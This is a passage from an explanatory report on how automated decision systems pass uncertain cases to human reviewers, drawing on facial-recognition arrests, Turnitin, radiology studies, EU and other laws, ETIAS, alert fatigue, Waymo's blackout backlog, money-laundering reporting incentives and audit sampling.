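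A reason for agreeing should therefore cite evidence that did not come from the system. According to a summary by the ACLU (2024), the Detroit settlement requires a detective to document evidence independent of the lead and any line-up, and to get two supervisors to sign, before asking for a warrant. At the benefits agency, "I agree because the bank statement shows a deposit of 1,210" would be a more useful reason to record than "I agree because the payslip looks genuine", since the system had already read the payslip and had left the case unresolved.

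### Withholding an unreliable number

A number is easily separated from its qualifications because it is short and looks exact. *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* (Biometric Update, 2025) reports that police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon for a crime some 300 miles from his home after software returned a "93 percent match". The score measures how alike two pictures look, not the probability that they show the same person, but a reader could take it for a 93% chance that Dillon was the suspect. A large database may also contain several people who score highly.

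Turnitin, whose software estimates how much of a student's text AI wrote, dealt with a similar problem by removing some numbers. In May 2023, the company began to put an asterisk beside scores below 20% because its detector produced more false positives in that range, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). Since July 2024, its reports have shown scores from 1% to 19% only as "*%", with no number and no highlighted passages, according to Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report*.

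A teacher who copied "14%" into an email to a disciplinary panel could easily leave out the asterisk, whereas "*%" contains no number to copy. But teachers can no longer tell 2% from 19% or see which passages the software flagged. The display also changes abruptly at 20%, although the detector's reliability probably does not. In the first six weeks, just under a tenth of 38.5 million submissions scored 20% or more, so the rule for low scores could affect many students. Turnitin's guide does not report whether false accusations became less common.

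The guide also distinguishes "*%" from 0%, a processing error, an unsuitable file (such as one with fewer than 300 words) and a submission made while detection was switched off. Using a blank for all of these would hide the differences. A gradebook that accepted only numbers could still lose them later, because it would have to record "*%" as zero or leave it blank.

An agency that leaves an uncalibrated score out of the record can still keep it in a restricted log so engineers can check how reliable it was.

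### Does keeping the system's answer change the review?

Knowing that a record will be permanent may influence a reviewer. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan for a possible tumour.

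The first session had no AI. In the others, the radiologists saw results that they believed came from AI programs, but the researchers had chosen the answers and made 12 of them wrong. In one session, the radiologists heard that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that the researchers would delete them. On the 12 X-rays with wrong AI results, the radiologists' error rates were:

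| Session | Unnecessary scan, when the AI wrongly reported "abnormal" | Missed cancer, when the AI wrongly reported "normal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI results deleted | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI results kept | 86.0% | 33.0% |

The rates of missed cancers and unnecessary scans were both higher when the radiologists believed that the file would keep the AI's results, but only the increase in unnecessary scans was statistically significant. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI feels safer when a lawyer could later find any disagreement in the file.

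This is weak evidence for a large claim. The researchers excluded one radiologist who doubted the cover story, which left five who each judged eight X-rays with a false "abnormal" result. A gap of 5.5 percentage points is about two of those 40 judgements. The radiologists also knew they were in a study and faced no real lawsuits. Seeing a wrong result had a much larger effect than believing it would be kept on file.

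Deleting the system's answer would be a poor remedy, because nobody could later discover that a wrong answer had misled the reviewer. The agency could keep the answer but record the reviewer's view before revealing the system's answer. It could also tell reviewers that it will judge them on how they use the evidence and will not count disagreeing with the system as a mistake. Bernstein and colleagues did not test these measures or ask the radiologists to write down their reasons.

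### What do fuller records cost?

A fuller record keeps more personal information and can prolong an old suspicion. Gatlin's photograph was in the police database because of earlier arrests, including one on a burglary charge that prosecutors had dropped. Vernau told the Post he was still trying to clear the charges from his record after prosecutors abandoned his case. At the benefits agency, a note that "the income sources disagree" could make officers suspicious of the claimant for years, even if the employer later admits a typing error.

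The agency can limit this by circulating only the states, the reason for passing and the reopening event, and restricting access to the documents. Once the time for appeals has passed, it could delete the bank statement and keep a line stating which income figure it confirmed. If it keeps the determination, it should also keep the qualification, because otherwise later readers would not see the determination's limits.

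Reviewers who fear blame may also write defensively, adding "further evidence could change this decision" to every claim or marking easy claims "provisional". The form can discourage this by requiring reviewers to name a specific doubt or write "none", and to give a reopening event and a date for every provisional decision, so that unnecessary caution creates work. Reviewers who write mainly for an auditor may still list every procedure and omit the fact that settled the case, so the form should ask for that fact first.

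The time spent on a full record is its easiest cost to estimate. Suppose the record adds 5 to the invented cost of 15 for a review, and an error costs 500. The record then saves more than it costs if it prevents more than one error in every 100 reviewed claims. The software can copy the inputs, dates, version, thresholds and reason for referral from its own log, which the law may require anyway. The reviewer then need only write the decision, the reasons, the remaining doubt and the event that would reopen the case. Two lines may be enough for a claim that one bank statement has settled.

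## What do laws and official rules require?

Most laws on automated decisions give the person affected a right to human involvement or to an explanation, and leave the organisation to work out what its reviewer should receive. If the invented agency were in the European Union, it would have to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, and probably also the AI Act, whose main duties have not yet taken effect.

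### How much human involvement does the GDPR require?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include safeguards. The article does not specify what the human reviewer must see.

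The Court of Justice of the EU, in its SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023, made it harder for organisations to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign each result. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

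The Court did not define how much reliance on a score is too much, but the ruling matters for what information a system hands over to a reviewer. A benefits officer who receives only "50% likely to be eligible" has little to go on except the score, but could reach their own decision if they also received both income figures.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court considered what the affected person must be told. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. Article 15 of the GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court ruled that the explanation must show, concisely and intelligibly, how the check used her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The Court suggested that it might be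 enough to tell her the extent to which different data would have changed the outcome. For the invented claim, the agency could explain that a return below 1,600 would have made the claimant eligible under both documents.

If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see.

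### What does the AI Act add?

The AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them. Systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits generally count as high-risk. A program that only applies rules written by people would probably fall outside the Act, even if it decided thousands of claims.

For high-risk systems, five articles affect the hand-over:

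- Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically in a log.
- Article 13 requires instructions that tell the deployer how accurate the system is, when it is likely to fail and how to interpret its output.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names.
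- Article 26 requires deployers to give this task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- Article 86 lets a person affected by certain decisions obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Most of this concerns the system in general. A reviewer could read in the instructions that the software errs on 8% of claims from self-employed people, but would learn nothing there about the two incomes in claim 2207. Article 12 also leaves open what most logs must contain. The six-month minimum for keeping logs could be too short for an agency whose claimants appeal later, unless another law requires it to keep them longer.

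The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, which includes facial recognition in public places. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match and who verified the result. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities if it would be disproportionate. A second reviewer offers limited protection if both reviewers see the same resemblance, as the two analysts did in Porcha Woodruff's case.

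None of these high-risk duties binds the agency yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the other four, but it covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, so a claimant may not be able to rely on it before December 2027 either.

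Technical standards are supposed to turn these duties into specifications that engineers can build to. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have been working on one for logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1. It was still a draft in November 2025, when the European Commission proposed the postponement, citing the late standards as a reason. Once the EU has published a reference to such a standard, a provider that follows it can presume its system meets the duties the standard covers. The standard could therefore shape what a hand-over contains more than the articles do.

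### ETIAS, a law that specifies the hand-over

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* sets out the hand-over to human reviewers step by step. It creates the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), which will check people who can visit Europe without a visa before they travel. *Regulation (EU) 2021/1152* later changed several of the steps.

ETIAS is not operating yet. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* reported in August 2026 that the EU had postponed the launch indefinitely. Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe* reported in November 2026 that the EU's official site still gave no date and was not accepting applications, although a Czech embassy notice listed an expected launch in 2027. The procedure is therefore an example of what a law can require, but nobody has yet seen how well it works.

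Software called the Central System checks each application against police, border and Interpol databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators, which are profiles built from features such as nationality, age range and occupation. If it finds no match, it issues the authorisation without human involvement. Any match is called a hit, and the European Union's amended rules count a partial match as one. An applicant could therefore trigger a hit by having the same surname and date of birth as someone whom France has barred from entering. The software can't refuse an application by itself.

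The invented applicant's partial match goes to the Central Unit, a team at the EU's border agency. Its staff have 12 hours to check whether the alert concerns this applicant. If the alert gives a different place of birth and passport, and the staff conclude it concerns someone else, they delete the false hit. The system then issues the authorisation if there was no other hit. If the data match or doubts remain about the applicant's identity, the case goes to a National Unit, an office in one of the participating countries.

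The regulation also determines which country reviews the case. This is normally the country that supplied the data behind the hit, here France. If several countries supplied data, arrest alerts take priority over entry bans, and entry bans over reports of lost or stolen documents. If no country supplied data, the case goes to the country the applicant plans to visit first. France is a sensible choice for this applicant because its officials can find out why France issued the ban, which gives the reviewer access to evidence the software lacked.

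Each participant sees different information:

| Participant | What it sees | Time limit | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central System | The application and the databases it searches | None stated | Issue an authorisation if there is no hit |
| Central Unit | The application, linked earlier applications and all hits except those from the watchlist | 12 hours | Delete a false hit or pass the case on |
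| National Unit | The application, linked applications and all hits, with read-only access to several other EU databases | 96 hours from the application | Issue or refuse an authorisation, or ask for more information |
| Another country that supplied data | The application file | 60 hours | Give a reasoned opinion; a negative one forces a refusal |
| Europol, the EU's police agency, if it supplied data | The relevant parts of the file, but never the applicant's education | 60 hours | Give a reasoned opinion, which the National Unit can overrule |

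Watchlist hits go straight to a National Unit because Central Unit staff are not allowed to see them. When Central Unit staff confirm any other database hit or remain in doubt about it, the file keeps the reference number of the record that caused the hit, so the next reviewer can find that record.

### What the national officer decides

How much the officer can decide depends on the type of hit. If a database alert shows that the applicant is barred from entry, or that the travel document has been reported stolen, the National Unit must refuse, so the officer decides only whether the alert matches the applicant. For most other hits, the officer must assess the risk and decide whether to refuse.

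The rule is strictest for risk indicators. Under the European Union's regulation, the National Unit may "in no circumstances" decide automatically because an applicant matches a risk indicator, and must assess each applicant individually. An applicant who fits a profile has done nothing that an officer could verify, so the match alone is not a reason to refuse.

Under the 2021 amendments, if an applicant has a relevant criminal record but no country has barred them from entry, the officer must give particular weight to the absence of a ban. A country that knew of the conviction might have issued one if it considered the person dangerous. A hand-over can easily omit the absence of a ban, because software that lists hits has no entry for something it did not find.

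An officer who lacks information can ask the applicant for it. The request must state exactly what is needed, come from a fixed list of options and ask only for what the assessment requires. The applicant has ten days to reply. If serious doubts remain, the officer can, as a last resort, invite the applicant to an interview at a consulate. The officer must tell the interviewer which points to cover, and these must relate to the reason for the interview. The interviewer gives a reasoned opinion, which goes into the file the same day. This hand-over is better specified than the earlier one from the software to the officer, because the interviewer receives specific points to cover as well as the file.

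The regulation also sets default outcomes for when someone fails to respond. If another country or Europol misses its 60-hour deadline, its opinion counts as positive. A slow office therefore can't block a traveller, but its silence may look like approval when nobody has read the file. An applicant who misses the interview is refused. If the Central Unit takes its full 12 hours and another country then takes its full 60, the officer has only 24 of the 96 hours left. A request for documents gives the officer another 96 hours after they arrive.

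The officer must eventually issue or refuse the authorisation, but can issue it with a doubt attached. The EU's data protection watchdog, EDPS (2020), describes two flags that an officer can add. "Doubts to be lifted" is a recommendation for a more thorough check at the border, while "false hit/no grounds for refusal" is meant to stop border guards from treating a settled hit as a new one. The first flag works much like the "provisional" state in the invented agency's record, because the border check is a named event at which someone will look again.

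The officer must also record the result of the assessment and justify the decision to issue or refuse. The system adds the time of each operation, the data linked to the hit and the officer's name. An officer who overrules a negative opinion from Europol must justify that as well.

A refused applicant is told which office made the decision. European Union rules also require the refusal to give the legal ground in enough detail for the applicant to appeal. The officer must select at least one ground on the European Union's standard refusal form, which also has a field for the relevant facts and further reasoning. During an appeal, the applicant can see the information in the file, within the limits of data protection law. An earlier refusal appears among the applications linked to a new one, but European Union rules forbid officers to refuse the new application automatically because of it.

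The articles on processing contain less detail about how the software should present this information. For example, they do not require it to highlight the fields that differ in a partial match or to list what the Central Unit could not check. An officer could receive everything the law prescribes and still have to search the file for the reason to doubt the match.

### The UK, Canada, California and Arizona

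The UK has moved away from the EU's approach. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026, generally permits significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. The organisation must inform the people affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and let them obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records, so they would cover the agency's sickness allowance.

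A decision counts as solely automated under the Act if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act does not specify what the reviewer must read, but a reviewer who hasn't seen the evidence probably couldn't be meaningfully involved.

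Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. Departments rate each system's impact from level I to level IV, and a person must make the final decision at the two highest levels. The directive also calls for training employees to review and explain the system's results. Its most detailed requirements on content are for the explanation given to the client. For systems with more than a minor impact, this explanation must cover the system's role, the data and criteria it used, its output and the main factors behind the decision. Giving the officer the same explanation before the decision would provide most of the material for a good hand-over record.

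California's rules on automated decision-making technology cover businesses that use it to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in significant decisions, including those on jobs, loans and housing. These businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. Human involvement takes a decision outside the rules only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A person who sees only a score could not meet the second condition if other relevant information existed. But the rules do not require the software to supply that information, and they apply to private businesses, so they would not cover a state benefits office.

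Since 1 July 2026, Arizona's HB 2175 has required a health insurer's medical director to individually review any denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise "independent medical judgment" and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, which would include software. The law does not require the insurer to show the director which part of the patient's record the software flagged as insufficient.

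### Where do the rules cover content?

| Rule | Status | What the human must be able to do | What the human must receive about the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies | Intervene when the person asks, under some exceptions | Not specified |
| AI Act | High-risk duties from December 2027 | Interpret, disregard and reverse the output | An output they can interpret, with no general list of case details |
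| ETIAS | Not operating | Assess most hits individually and justify the decision | The application, linked applications and hits |
| UK Act | Applies | Take a meaningful part in the decision | Not specified |
| Canadian directive | Applies | Make the final decision at levels III and IV | Not specified; the client receives an explanation |
| California rules | Compliance by January 2027 | Analyse the output and change the decision | Not specified, though they must analyse relevant information |
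| Arizona HB 2175 | Applies | Exercise independent medical judgement | Not specified |

Only ETIAS prescribes what the reviewer sees, where the case goes and what happens if someone does not answer. Most of the other rules demand competence, authority or judgement from the reviewer, but an organisation could formally meet several of these demands with a qualified officer and a record that reads "Low confidence, please review".

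### Should the law prescribe the contents?

The strongest reason to let each sector decide what a handoff must contain is that reviewers need different information. A border officer has days to compare identities, while a driver taking over from a car may have seconds. A list that covered both would be too vague to help either. Detailed lists also go out of date. The EU changed which databases ETIAS searches and which hits the Central Unit sees before the system had handled any applications. A sector regulator can usually revise its guidance faster than a parliament can amend a law.

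Prescribing too much could also lead to over-reporting. If the law required the record to include every discrepancy, the hypothetical agency would have to report the abbreviated street name. Legislators would also have little evidence for deciding what the record should contain, since neither CHAP nor BLINDSPOT has reported testing its design with reviewers.

One argument for prescribing what the record must contain is that an organisation that saves money on reviews has little incentive to keep a good record if a signature satisfies the law. A requirement for "meaningful" involvement is also hard to enforce, because a court has to reconstruct what the reviewer considered, perhaps years later. Checking whether a record contains a reason for passing the case to a reviewer is much easier. The people affected usually can't see the hand-over, so they are badly placed to demand a better one.

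A general law could avoid much of the conflict by requiring handoffs to include a few items and letting each sector decide their format. The items could be the question the system could not answer, the evidence on each side, what nobody has checked, and what happens if the deadline passes. They would suit cases involving benefit claims, visa-free travellers and insurance denials. The law would have to exclude decisions that leave no time to read, such as when a car needs its driver to brake.

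## How can an organisation tell whether it passes on too many cases or too few?

Suppose the invented agency receives 10,000 claims, and 100 of them need a person because the system would get them wrong. Its filter flags 90% of these, but also 10% of the other 9,900. Reviewers therefore receive 90 claims that need a person and 990 that don't, so only about 8% of the 1,080 claims they review need them. The ten claims that the filter missed are somewhere among the 8,920 that the system decided itself.

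The share of flagged claims that need a person is low mainly because such claims are rare. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% would increase the share to only 9%. Cutting the rate of wrong flags from 10% to 1% would shrink the queue to 189 claims, 48% of which would need a person.

Whether 8% is too low depends on what reviews and errors cost. Under the cost rule, with the agency's usual figures, passing on a claim pays only if the system's chance of being wrong is above 11%, so this queue costs more than it saves. If reviewers never made mistakes, the break-even point would be 3%, and the queue would be worth its cost.

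The agency can log the system's tentative answer where the reviewer can't see it, then measure the share of cases in which the reviewer decides differently. Somebody has to check a sample of those cases, because the reviewer will be wrong in some of them.

### What needless cases do to attention

A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in 11 claims out of 12 may start to approve the twelfth without reading it. Hospitals have long had this problem, which they call alert fatigue. Their software warns clinicians about allergies, doses and drug interactions, and clinicians can dismiss, or "override", the warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research that found override rates of 49% to 96% for drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, overriding can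 become a habit, which leads clinicians to miss the alerts that could prevent harm as well.

A filter that finds more of the difficult cases can lead to fewer correct decisions if it also passes on so many routine ones that reviewers become less attentive. Suppose that a stricter filter finds only 80 of the agency's 100 difficult claims and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Reviewers receive 179 claims, and because nearly half are difficult, they stay alert and correctly decide 95% of the difficult ones, or 76. With the original filter, they receive 90 difficult claims among 1,080 and correctly decide only 70% of them, or 63. The stricter filter leads to 13 more correct decisions on difficult claims, even though it misses 20 of them and the original misses 10.

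The evidence that volume itself reduces attention is weaker than the override rates suggest. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study in British hospitals. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them, and reported a greater loss of vigilance, than nurses who received fewer than ten. But the study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and compared different nurses at one time. The busiest wards may both produce more alerts and tire nurses more.

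Clinicians can also be right to override most alerts. At one hospital in the review of shared decision support, the system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, of which 92% were later classed as clinically insignificant. Clinicians who heeded every important alert and dismissed the rest would have overridden 92% of them. The hospital redesigned the system and cut the alerts by 75%, to about 12 per admission. If the new system kept all the important alerts, they would make up about a third of the total.

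Clinicians' reasons for overriding alerts are more informative than the override rate. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of an alert about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease, clinicians overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts. Their most common reason was that they would repeat the measurement, which is a sensible response to one high reading. Overrides are therefore an ambiguous sign of alert fatigue. Yet *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* points out that researchers have largely inferred fatigue from overrides and response times.

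Sometimes the alert itself is faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that asks doctors to verify a new patient's home medicines, but appears too early if they open the task before the pharmacist has finished. Training doctors to pay more attention would not fix this alert. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* advises managers to monitor several measures together, including how many alerts each role receives, how often staff can act on them, why staff override them and what happens to patients afterwards.

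### Waymo's requests for confirmation in a blackout

Over-reporting can also come in a sudden surge. Waymo's driverless taxis can send a question to a remote worker when their software can't determine what to do. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the cars were already designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but occasionally send a request for a person to confirm the safest choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

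San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. This figure may count stops rather than separate cars, since *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* (Jacobs) puts the company's entire Bay Area fleet at more than 800. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company magazine investigation, reports almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters, including a crew heading to the substation fire.

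City staff also had to wait when they tried to report the blocked roads. They called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and in one case waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The outage began at 1:09 p.m., Smart Cities Dive reports. Waymo was still carrying passengers at 4 p.m. and paused the service at 6 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

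Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He argued that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars got into difficulty. The company later disclosed that about 70 remote workers are available at any time for its whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts the fleet at 2,500 cars, which means roughly 36 cars per worker. CBS News also reports that the mobile network failed and cars lost contact with the company, so some may have stalled for that reason and not because of the backlog.

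Suppose, for illustration, that remote workers can answer 60 requests an hour and normally receive 54. If requests rise fivefold to 270 an hour, the queue grows by 210 every hour. After three hours, 630 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait ten and a half hours if the workers take them in order. Once requests return to normal, the workers can answer only six more requests an hour than they receive, so clearing the backlog would take 105 hours. Doubling the staff would still leave the queue growing by 150 an hour during the surge.

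The normal load was already risky. If requests arrive at random and take varying times to answer, the simplest model in queueing theory gives

average wait = λ ÷ (μ × (μ − λ))

where λ is the number of requests per hour and μ the number the workers can answer. At 30 requests an hour, the average wait is one minute. At 54 it is nine minutes, which is a long time for a car in a junction, although the workers are keeping up.

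Waymo said it had set up the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, when it had fewer cars. Its main remedy was to send the cars information about regional power outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". In the invented example, 216 of the 270 requests come from the blackout, so one message that settled all of them would return the load to 54 requests. At a city hearing, the company also described a triage system for deciding which problems to handle first, further training for hotline staff and changes to the driving software.

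The remedy reduces requests for help, but it may also let a car cross when a person would have stopped it. To judge the balance, Waymo would need to know how often a remote worker's answer changed what the car did, which is hard to establish. Waymo said in a filing to California's regulator that without an expert's review of each stop, nobody can always be certain that remote help was necessary.

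Information about power outages also doesn't help when a different problem affects many cars at once. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that the company paused its service there again in November 2026, after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that require back-up remote staff for emergencies. An agency could prepare for a similar surge, such as a payroll company sending thousands of wrong returns on the same day, by agreeing in advance who may stop the system and at what queue length.

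### Penalties that produce too many reports

An organisation may also pass on too much because it is penalised only for holding back. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modelled this for banks, which must report suspicious transactions to the government. The government fines a bank for failing to report a transaction that later proves to be money laundering, but not for reporting an innocent one.

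In the model, a share α of transactions is laundering. A bank that monitors a transaction receives a signal, "suspicious" or "not suspicious", which is right with probability δ. It then decides whether to report, but it cannot pass on the signal itself, so the government sees only whether a report exists. The chance that a suspicious transaction really is laundering is

αδ ÷ (αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ))

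If 10% of transactions are laundering and the bank's signal is right 80% of the time (invented values), a suspicious transaction has a 31% chance of being laundering and an unsuspicious one has a 2.7% chance. The government therefore learns a lot from each report as long as the bank reports only suspicious transactions. If the bank reports everything, a reported transaction has a 10% chance of being laundering, the same as one picked at random, so the government learns nothing from the reports.

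A bank will report a transaction when the expected fine for not reporting it exceeds the cost of a report. Suppose a report costs 10 and the government discovers half of all unreported laundering. The bank then saves money by reporting a suspicious transaction if the fine is above 65, and an unsuspicious one if the fine is above 740. A fine between those figures leads it to report only the suspicious transactions, which makes its reports useful, but a fine of 1,000 leads it to report every transaction.

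Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report. In this example, a fee of 10 would double the cost of a report and raise the upper limit to 1,480, so a fine of 1,000 would no longer cause over-reporting. The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. A government that takes laundering more seriously investigates more, which makes failing to report riskier for banks even if the fine stays the same. If it discovered 80% of unreported laundering instead of half, the upper limit would fall from 740 to about 460. If fines are too low, however, banks have no reason to pay for monitoring.

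As evidence, Takáts points out that American fines and reports both rose over about a decade while prosecutions for laundering fell, although estimates of the amount laundered were stable. Prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons. In Italy, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* that inspections led banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones, which suggests that pressure does not have to ruin the reports.

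The same incentive could arise at the benefits agency if its contract with a software supplier penalised wrong automatic decisions but not needless referrals. The supplier could then avoid every penalty by passing on every claim. A charge for each needless referral would work like Takáts's fee. A good hand-over record also reduces the problem, because the reviewer can see why the system passed the claim on, not just that it did.

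### Reports of child abuse material in the United States

American online companies must report suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which makes the reports available to police. In 2025, eight companies sent more than 17 million reports, 81% of the total, according to the US Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. The committee's chairman, Charles Grassley, opened an inquiry in April 2026 after NCMEC told him that police could not use many of these reports.

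Amazon's reports are the clearest case of over-reporting. The company scanned public web pages for known abuse material before using them to train AI models, and automatically reported 1,098,047 possible instances. In a letter to Grassley, Amazon (2026) disclosed that human reviewers later found 99.60% of these to be false positives. It confirmed 4,376 and retracted the rest.

A spokesperson had earlier said that Amazon deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold", according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). This makes sense for cleaning training data. Amazon scanned billions of items, so losing a million harmless ones matters little, and keeping an abusive image would be far worse. But a false report to NCMEC takes up the time of people who investigate crimes against children. Reporting therefore needed a different threshold from data cleaning,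 or a human check before reports were sent.

The reports also lacked any information about a suspect or location that police could act on, so even the 4,376 genuine ones among the 1.1 million were of no use to police at first. They distorted the statistics too. NCMEC's form has a box marked "Generative AI", and Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that companies mean different things when they tick it. Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, so anyone who took the total as a count of abuse images made with AI would have been badly wrong.

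When recipients cannot use a company's reports, the company may need to include more detail rather than send fewer reports. NCMEC initially found more than 90% of X.AI's reports unusable because they contained too little about the user. X.AI later resubmitted all of them with more information, including locations. Meta (2026) describes a similar problem with software that estimates whether a user who claims to be an adult is really a child. Police told Meta that its reports did not explain the software well enough for a judge to authorise a request for records. Meta then added the user's profile text, at least 30 messages from the conversation and an explanation of the technology.

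By August 2026, NCMEC had reported that all eight companies had "significantly" improved their reporting, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. People at Amazon now confirm such material before the company reports it, and the reports include the web address. The committee credits its own inquiry for the improvement and gives no new figure for the share of reports that police can use. Takáts's model would predict that fear of penalties caused the excess, but this history does not show that it did, although Meta attributes part of a surge in its reports to a new law, the REPORT Act.

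### Finding the cases that never reached a reviewer

Managers can find cases that were passed on unnecessarily by inspecting the review queue, but cases that the system should have passed on never reach the queue and look like all the others that the system decided.

One way to detect that a system passes on too few cases is to compare its reports with those from another source. NCMEC noticed that the gaming platform Roblox sent very few reports of sadistic exploitation compared with the number the public sent about the platform. NCMEC also compared its own labels with those of the companies that sent reports. Between January 2023 and December 2025, its staff classed more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies had labelled just over 11,000.

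Appeals give the benefits agency a similar but lopsided comparison. Some people whom the system wrongly refuses will appeal, but those it wrongly pays have no reason to. Claimants who don't know they can appeal will also be missing.

An audit avoids this bias by sampling at random from the cases that the system closed. Suppose it closed 20,000 claims, and experienced reviewers examine 400 of them and find six that it should have passed on. That is 1.5%, or about 300 claims in total. Six is a small number, so the estimate is rough. A standard formula for small counts, Wilson's interval, gives the range:

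(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.015, n is 400, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 0.7% to 3.2%, or roughly 140 to 650 claims. A sample of 1,600 with 24 missed claims would narrow the range to about 200 to 440 claims, but would take four times as much work. If the auditors found no missed claims in 400, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, or 150 claims.

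The audit also shows what share of the difficult claims the system catches. Suppose the system passed on another 1,200 claims in the same period, and 700 of them needed a person. With 300 missed, it caught about 70% of the claims that needed one. The uncertainty in the audit alone means the share could be anywhere from 52% to 83%.

The agency may want to sample more heavily where it expects more missed claims, but it then has to weight the results. Suppose auditors check 200 of the 2,000 claims closest to the threshold and find five missed, then check 200 of the other 18,000 and find one. Applying the combined rate of six in 400 to all 20,000 claims would give an estimate of 300 missed claims. The correct method scales up each group separately, which gives 50 in the first group and 90 in the second, or 140 in total.

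Auditors, like reviewers, should decide each claim before they see the system's determination. They also need the full file and the software's log, because a closing note may overstate what the software checked. Sometimes the error appears in neither the file nor the log, and the auditor has to call the employer.

A manager who wants a low figure can also manipulate the audit by leaving out a difficult type of claim, letting the system's own designers do the checking, or defining "should have been passed on" so narrowly that only cases with a proven wrong payment count. Someone outside the team should choose the sample and set the definition before the checking starts.

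### Other controls, and how people can game them

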